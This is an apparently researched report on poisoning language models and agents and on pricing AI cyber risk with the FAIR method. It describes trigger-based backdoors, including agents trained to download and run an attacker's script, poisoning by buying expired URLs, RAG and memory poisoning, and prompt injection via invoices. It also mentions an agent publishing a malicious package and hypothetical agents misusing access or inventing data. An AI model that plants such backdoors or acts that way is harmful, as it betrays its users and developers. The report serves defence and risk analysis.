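Attackers can also poison datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose contents developers download later. They can buy a listed address after it expires and change what is there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60. A developer could detect the change by comparing each download with a digital fingerprint taken when the list was made.

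A poisoned page that reaches the training set may still have no effect. Later training on clean data can overwrite what the model learned from the page, testers may find the harmful behaviour before release, or the software around the model may block it.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports evidence that an attacker does not have to control a given percentage of the training data, contrary to what most researchers assumed until recently. The researchers, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that made language models write gibberish.

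Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers wanted the model to produce similar nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scaled the training data with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also did extra runs that varied the amount of clean text, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

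The researchers tested each model on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would have been harder to poison. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier work, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, and more for each larger one. If the number needed stays near 250, growing training sets help the attacker, who has more places to publish the documents and needs to write hardly any more of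 them.

A likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, every clean record pulled the parameter back towards 0. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution that remains.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed or the attack's success.

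The main experiment planted a very mild behaviour, though: the model wrote gibberish after an odd word, a nuisance that users would notice at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

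The researchers also didn't train the pretrained models further to become assistants, and additional training on clean data weakened the German backdoor. They placed the poison directly in the training data. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited more by getting their data accepted than by the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

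This also makes it risky to combine the experiment with Graf and colleagues' survival rates. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. The gibberish is also the kind of text that rewriting removed.

### Planting more harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried something closer to a real attack. They trained agents that turn a user's request into commands for a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could replace that script at any time, and so could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to install ransomware.

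One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might type without any help from the attacker. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents, then fine-tuned the models on clean data and trained them further on computer tasks. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the malicious command.

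| Model size (parameters) | File path trigger | Rare character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results come from poisoned documents that presented the rule as an ordinary fact, for example in a note about a software update. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the success rate for the largest model with the file path trigger was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning replaces a learned pattern of replies more easily than a learned belief.

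Much smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it did so for 0.8%. The difference is probably noise, especially as each figure comes from a single training run. These runs used only the rare characters, and the file path might have worked better.

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor therefore isn't always 250. The two experiments are compatible because Souly and colleagues compared the same behaviour across models of different sizes, while Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of data, so their results can't show whether extra clean text would have made the poisoned documents less effective.

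In 2026, Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data can remove much of the effect. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poisoned data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

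Larger models lost more of the poison's effect in this experiment but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' study. The kind of poison may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions could weaken a preference between brands, but the fine-tuning data is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so neither shows what would happen in those.

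An attacker can also skip pretraining and alter an existing model. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. This attack does not have to get past a web filter, but the attacker has to persuade somebody to use the altered model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger that poisoned datasets or poisoned saved copies of models could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

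### What a model learned and what it reads

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's internal manuals, and adds the results to the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the model's answers. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers this attack, and MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers planting text in an agent's memory or current conversation.

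Neither attack changes the model's parameters. If a company finds the planted text and deletes it, the bad answers should stop, unless the agent has copied the text elsewhere. Deleting poisoned training data doesn't fix a model already trained on it, so the company has to retrain or replace the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that poisoned a collection with only five malicious documents for each targeted question and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

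An AI search engine might repeat a false claim from a web page the same day, and a crawler might collect the same page to train a model released the following year. The first effect is much easier to observe, so news reports about "poisoned AI" often describe pages a model retrieved during a search rather than data it was trained on.

### Cases outside the laboratory

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false information to AI systems. Such groups once got the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary could have drawn on a web page it had just retrieved, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone changed a trained model.

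According to a passage that Automation Switch quotes, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had made 50 distinct attempts over 60 days to influence AI assistants' memories. The companies used prompts intended to make the assistants remember and favour their products. These were real attacks, but they again targeted memory rather than training data.

The clearest attempt to poison training data is Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026) explains in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, so the FAIR taxonomy would class them as hacktivists. One person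 involved told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies, which could also make some of them insiders.

Nobody has shown that the project damaged a model. It aims to degrade models in general, so the share of the data that is poisoned matters, and developers may be able to filter out the faulty code. An analyst could count the project as a threat event, but not yet as a loss.

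MITRE labels training data poisoning "Realized", so it counts at least one real incident. Huwyler calls poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk. That may be right, but a backdoor can stay unused for years before it causes a loss.

### Provenance, filtering and backdoor tests

Developers can make poisoning harder by recording the source of each training document and giving less weight to sources that anyone can edit. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from a page's main text, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to find text added later. These measures also remove some useful writing, which matters more for languages with little text online. Those are also the languages in which an attacker could most easily supply a large part of the data.

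If a small fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, filtering has to be almost perfect. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned pages still misses 250. A filter could catch the SUDO documents by searching for an odd string that keeps appearing before nonsense. Hu and colleagues' poisoned text would be harder to catch because it reads like ordinary technical writing and can use a normal file path as its trigger.

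Poisoning is also hard to detect by testing the finished model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch".

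Even so, Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. This helps a developer that keeps and searches its training data. A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't search the training data and has to rely on the publisher's reputation.

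Because no test can rule out a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. A company can block commands that download and run unknown scripts, or use the same approval rules and sandboxes that defend against prompt injection. These measures work whatever the trigger is. They would do less against a backdoor that makes a coding agent write subtly insecure programs, because the harmful action there is an ordinary edit to a file. Hu and colleagues didn't test that kind of backdoor.

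### AI agents as poisoners

Poisoning doesn't require an AI agent, because ordinary browser automation can post comments and Poison Fountain depends on people who run websites. But an agent could do much of the work of producing and publishing poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues have already used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write poisoned documents. It wrote on 10,000 technical topics and in up to 50 styles so that they could train the backdoor on varied examples. The researchers planned the attack and put the documents into the training data themselves, so the model was a writing tool rather than an agent.

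Agents have also published malicious material on the real internet, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its software package, though not to affect a future model's training. The abilities a poisoning campaign would need have therefore appeared separately, but no agent in these cases combined them to poison a training set.

An agent with write access to a training pipeline could poison the data without getting past crawlers and web filters. Such access already exists, since Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data for later ones. Anthropic's risk reporting considers whether a model could poison this data. Poisoning of this kind is hypothetical, and the incidents that developers and AISI disclosed in 2026 did not involve it.

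If a hacktivist uses an agent to post poisoned comments, the hacktivist is still the threat actor. An outsider could also hide instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that turns pages into training examples. That attack would begin with prompt injection and end with training data poisoning, so the scenario should include both.

A self-directed agent that corrupts training data is harder to classify. It might fill gaps in a dataset with invented answers because its task rewards complete records. MITRE's definition of poisoning assumes an adversary, and this case has none, so an analyst would do better to record it as accidental data corruption with the agent as the threat. A developer that logs which agent wrote each record can find and remove all of a suspect agent's work before the next training run, whether the corruption was deliberate or accidental.

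## Turning the entries into risk scenarios with numbers

Once a scenario is complete, an analyst can express its risk in money by estimating how often the threat actor will act, how likely each act is to cause a loss, and how much the loss will cost.

### The FAIR calculation

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the formal standard for the method, defines risk as "The probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The calculation has two steps:

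Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Average annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Suppose criminals attack a company 10 times a year, each attack has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $80,000. The company can expect 0.5 losses a year, or one every two years, at an average annual cost of $40,000.

An analyst who can't estimate these inputs directly can break them down. Threat event frequency depends on contact frequency, which is how often the actor is in a position to act, and on the probability that the actor then acts. Susceptibility depends on how the actor's capability compares with the strength of the company's defences.

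Loss magnitude combines primary loss, which comes directly from the event, with secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. Secondary loss doesn't follow every event. If a breach costs $100,000 to investigate and repair, and 40% of breaches lead to lawsuits that cost $500,000 on average, the average loss per breach is $100,000 + 0.4 × $500,000 = $300,000.

Under the standard, analysts should account for uncertainty in both the inputs and the results, for example by using ranges or probability distributions, but no particular distribution is required. Analysts often combine the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely the company is to lose more than a given amount, such as a 50% chance of losing over $100,000 in the next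 year.

### A scenario for each attack

These sentences follow the FAIR guide's template and use its categories:

- Cybercriminals impact company funds via account takeover that starts with indirect prompt injection in an emailed invoice, causing financial fraud.
- Cybercriminals impact customer billing via ransomware without data exfiltration that starts with evasion of an AI-based malware detector, causing business interruption and cyber extortion.
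- Cybercriminals impact a bank's cash via data corruption that starts with poisoning of the training data for its fraud detector, causing financial fraud.

The attack on the AI system appears only in the initial attack method, the part after "starts with", which Goyal and colleagues make optional. Without it, the invoice scenario would be nearly identical to the guide's example of fraud through phishing. But training staff to recognise phishing does not stop an AI assistant from following instructions in an invoice. Analysts should therefore treat the initial attack method as required for attacks on AI systems.

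The main methods also fit these scenarios awkwardly. In the invoice scenario, an analyst has to classify a fraudulent payment as "account takeover". None of the ten main methods covers a model that runs normally but makes a wrong decision, such as the insurer's model deceived by an altered photograph of a car. An analyst could add "manipulation of an automated decision" as an eleventh method. This method would also suit the bank scenario, in which the money leaves only when the poisoned model approves a fraudulent payment.

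Timing is another problem for the bank scenario. Goyal and colleagues define a risk scenario as a "time-bound, probable loss event", but poisoning can precede the loss by months. An attacker might corrupt the data in October, the bank might train a new model on it in January, and the attacker might start using the backdoor in June. The threat event and the loss would then fall in different years. The backdoor might also let through hundreds of payments.

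The analyst can count the poisoning campaign as a single threat event. Susceptibility is then the probability that the poison gets into the model and someone exploits it before the bank replaces the model. Loss magnitude is the total of all fraudulent payments made before the bank discovers the problem. Counting each payment as a separate event as well would double-count the losses.

### A calculation from start to finish

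This example applies the emailed-invoice scenario to a hypothetical company whose AI assistant reads suppliers' invoices and updates their bank details in the payment system. A campaign by one attacker counts as one threat event, however many messages it includes. All the inputs below are assumptions for illustration.

| Assumed input | Low | Most likely | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
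| Susceptibility | 2% | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Loss per event | $50,000 | $100,000 | $750,000 | $200,000 |

The averages give the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme. For campaigns, the average is (2 + 4 × 4 + 12) ÷ 6 = 5. The formula comes from the PERT distribution, which is often used for estimates of this kind.

Multiplying the average number of campaigns by the average susceptibility gives 0.35 losses a year, or about one every three years. At $200,000 each, the average annual loss is $70,000. Using only the most likely values would have given 4 × 5% × $100,000 = $20,000. This figure is lower because each range extends much further above its most likely value than below it.

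Multiplying averages works only if the inputs are independent. If years with more campaigns also bring more skilled attackers, the true average will be higher than $70,000.

A simulation would also show how much the losses vary from year to year. For simplicity, suppose each input takes only the three values in the table, with a probability of one-sixth for each extreme and four-sixths for the most likely value. In a year with four campaigns and 5% susceptibility, the chance of no loss is 0.95^4, or 81%. Averaged over all nine combinations of campaigns and susceptibility, it is 74%. The company will probably lose nothing in a given year, but it has a 5% to 6% chance of at least one $750,000 loss, which is more than ten times the average annual loss.

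The calculation can also help the company choose a defence. It could have an employee phone each supplier to confirm new bank details. Suppose this stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and costs $25,000 a year in staff time. The average annual loss falls from $70,000 to $14,000, a saving of $56,000, which is more than the calls cost. An analyst who used only the most likely values would have expected the calls to save $16,000 and rejected them.

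### The agent that emails suppliers

The FAIR Institute has adapted its method for AI risks as FAIR-AIR. Its *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* begins with five sources of risk from generative AI: employees' use of unapproved tools, building a model, hosting applications on a model, using a managed model, and active cyberattacks. Analysts then write scenarios, quantify them, decide which to address first and compare the options for addressing them. The playbook's sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a tool such as ChatGPT in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is therefore $250,000 a year, but a small company might care more about whether it could survive a $5 million loss.

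The FAIR Institute applies the same steps to the supplier-scanning agent in its article on agents. It assumes that the agent scans 500 suppliers a day and that 0.5% of scans go wrong, producing a message that might sound like a legal threat or blackmail. That makes 2.5 bad messages a day, but the article gives 2.5 a week. The Institute estimates the primary loss at $50,000 to $250,000 per incident and the total at $6 million to $12 million a year.

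| Rate of bad messages | Messages a year | Annual loss at $50,000 each | Annual loss at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as the article states | 130 | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, as its inputs imply | About 913 | About $46 million | About $228 million |

Neither rate produces the stated range. The article also forecasts secondary losses of "millions" from brand damage and disrupted supply chains, which would widen the gap.

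Correcting the rate makes the total less believable, since few companies would keep an agent whose emails cost them $228 million a year. A bigger problem is that the calculation omits susceptibility and treats every bad message as a loss, although many suppliers would ignore a strange email or ask for an explanation. If one message in 100 led to a claim, the daily rate would give about nine losses a year, costing between $0.46 million and $2.3 million. The one-in-100 figure is also an assumption, but it changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of seven for the confusion between days and weeks.

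The article recommends $80,000 of safeguards, including human review of each email, and estimates that they would reduce the annual loss to less than $50,000. It uses the top of its range of annual losses to calculate a return of nearly 150 times the safeguards' cost. If one in every 100 bad messages led to a claim, the return would be about 5 to 28 times the cost, so the safeguards would still be worth buying.

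The article doesn't name a threat actor. If the model makes a false accusation by mistake, the agent is the threat and the intent is accidental. If someone plants text on a website to trick the agent into making the accusation, that person is the threat, perhaps a criminal or a rival of the supplier. The company could estimate the rate of mistakes by checking 1,000 of the agent's drafts, but the same check might find no injections because nobody had attempted one yet.

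### Counting the same attack twice

The overlap between AI agents and the human actor types can inflate the total in a risk register. Suppose criminals make four attempts a year against a company, two of them through AI agents. Susceptibility is 10% and each loss costs $500,000.

| Entries in the register | Calculation | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals | 4 × 10% × $500,000 | $200,000 |
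| Cybercriminals, plus a separate entry for AI agents | (4 + 2) × 10% × $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Cybercriminals working by hand, plus cybercriminals using agents | (2 + 2) × 10% × $500,000 | $200,000 |

The register with a separate entry for AI agents counts two of the attempts twice. Splitting the criminals into two groups avoids this and lets the analyst estimate each group separately. If attempts through agents succeeded 20% of the time, that group would account for $200,000 and the total would be $300,000. This total would be correct, but it matches the one in the faulty register, so a reviewer has to check that the attempts add up to four to find the error.

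Separating attacks that use agents is worthwhile only if it changes at least one input to the risk scenario. Agents may let criminals attack more often because each attempt takes less labour. They may also find weaknesses that the criminals would have missed, or steal more before anyone responds. Phishing in which AI only corrects the email's spelling probably doesn't need a separate entry. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better indicator of risk than the techniques they request.

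Frequency is harder to estimate for a self-directed agent. The FAIR Institute allows for "technological" threat agents in its standard and notes that not every thinking agent is rational, but it doesn't explain how to estimate the probability that an irrational one will act.

An analyst could start with the agent's work instead. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 accidentally gives an agent access to a system it shouldn't touch, and the agent misuses that access 5% of the time. Contact frequency is then 10 and threat event frequency 0.5 a year.

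### Nine models of attacks with AI assistance

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the organisation SaferAI, avoids this kind of double counting. It keeps human groups as the threat actors and treats AI as increasing their number, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they cause. The number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year corresponds to FAIR's threat event frequency, but for the whole world instead of one company.

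The nine models use a scale of attackers' operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states in their top-priority operations). The last column compares the estimated risk with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Risk with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and business email compromise | Largest rise |
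| OC2 | The same | Data theft and extortion using purchased credentials | Rise |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell access to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding services with traffic | Rise |
| OC3 | Small enterprises | Ransomware with data theft | Rise |
| OC3 | Large enterprises | Ransomware with data theft | Fall |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial systems | Rise |
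| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial systems | Rise |
| OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form | Fall |

For the baseline, the researchers used historical records, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts estimated each risk factor for AI systems that could solve hacking tasks at each of several levels of difficulty, drawn from two benchmarks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

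Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per risk model, so the researchers used human experts only for the model of ransomware against small enterprises. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the small-enterprise model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's. The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task difficulty.

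The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the values in each run from one expert. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven.

The two falls are only partly reassuring, because some of the decrease probably comes from how Claude expressed its uncertainty. Claude's explanations did suggest that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the highest values. As in the invoice example, the high end of a range can contribute much of the average.

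Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models assume that attackers have full access to AI capabilities and that defenders don't respond with new measures. They are also based on the AI systems available in October 2025, so they probably understate what attackers can now use. None of the models covers prompt injection, model evasion, data poisoning or self-directed agents.

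A company can still use the same structure. If AI raises the number of attempts in the double-counting example from four to six and susceptibility from 10% to 12%, the annual loss rises from $200,000 to $360,000. The company still needs only one entry for cybercriminals in its register.

### Data on frequency

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that little data exists on harm that can be linked directly to AI. The available figures for the three attacks in the FAIR taxonomy rarely measure what an analyst needs.

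IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of the roughly 600 organisations it studied had a breach involving an attack on an AI model or application. Of those organisations, 21% reported model evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning. That is about 16, 13 and 12 organisations, so a few different answers could change the order. IBM calls evasion "relatively rare", although it was the most common of the three in the study.

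The survey can't provide an annual frequency, because it included only organisations that had suffered a breach. The 13 or so cases of prompt injection are about 2% of that sample, not 2% of all companies in a year. In the next edition, the share with a breach targeting AI rose to more than 20% (IBM, 2026). Attacks may have become more common, but companies may also have started using more AI systems or become better at recognising such attacks.

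Researchers can search the web for the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Google used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages but leave out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives lower-bound estimates of how common injections are on real web pages.

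A company needs to know how often its own agent will read such a page. If one page in a million contained a relevant injection and the agent read 200,000 pages a year, it would encounter one about every five years. Both figures are assumptions, though the company could take the number of pages read from its own logs. The calculation leaves out injections that an attacker emails to the company, because their frequency doesn't depend on how common injections are on the web.

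Laboratory tests measure susceptibility, but their results vary so much that an analyst should check the test conditions before using them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites success rates of 50% to 80% against coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, far higher than the rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The chosen test should have a model and permissions similar to the scenario's, and the same definition of an attempt.

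For model evasion, a company's own records may be more useful than any survey. The company can estimate how much gets through by examining a random sample of the files or messages its detector passed and counting the harmful ones. However, many of those may have passed without anyone trying to fool the model. Counting blocked items instead would leave out the successful attacks.

Poisoning has the weakest data, because so many cases could go undetected.

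### Data on cost

The cost figures are more precise, but they also come from breached organisations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives an average of $5.89 million for breaches involving prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If prompt injection was as common among AI breaches as in the previous year, the $5.89 million average comes from only about 20 organisations. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists data poisoning among the most expensive attacks on AI but gives no figure.

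An analyst should use the $5.89 million average only in scenarios where the injection leads to a breach of similar size. Many successful injections cause no data breach, such as one that makes a shop's chatbot insult a customer, so the average should not be multiplied by the number of successful injections, let alone attempted ones.

IBM also reports that breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the overall figure. Adding $1 million to every scenario that involves an AI agent would be risky, because most of these attacks used deepfakes or AI-enabled malware, which don't necessarily require an agent. The attacks were also concentrated in energy and financial services, and the average cost across all breaches in financial services was $6.3 million. Some of the extra cost may reflect the victims' industry.

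The cost per record may also depend on the size of the breach. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the breaches in IBM's 2026 study involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records. In its article on agents, the FAIR Institute multiplies 500,000 personal records by $150 each to get a loss of $75 million. IBM's study contains no breach that large, so we can't tell from it whether the cost per record stays the same at that size. Some costs, such as the initial investigation, probably don't grow in proportion to the number of records.

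When the frequency is almost unknown, as with poisoning, an analyst can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a defence. Suppose a bank is considering a review of its training data that would cost $40,000 a year. It assumes that each successful poisoning would cost $2 million and that the review would prevent half of them. The review pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than 0.04 successful poisonings a year, or one every 25 years, because 0.04 × 50% × $2 million = $40,000. Experts who can't give a precise frequency may still be able to agree on whether it is above or below that level.
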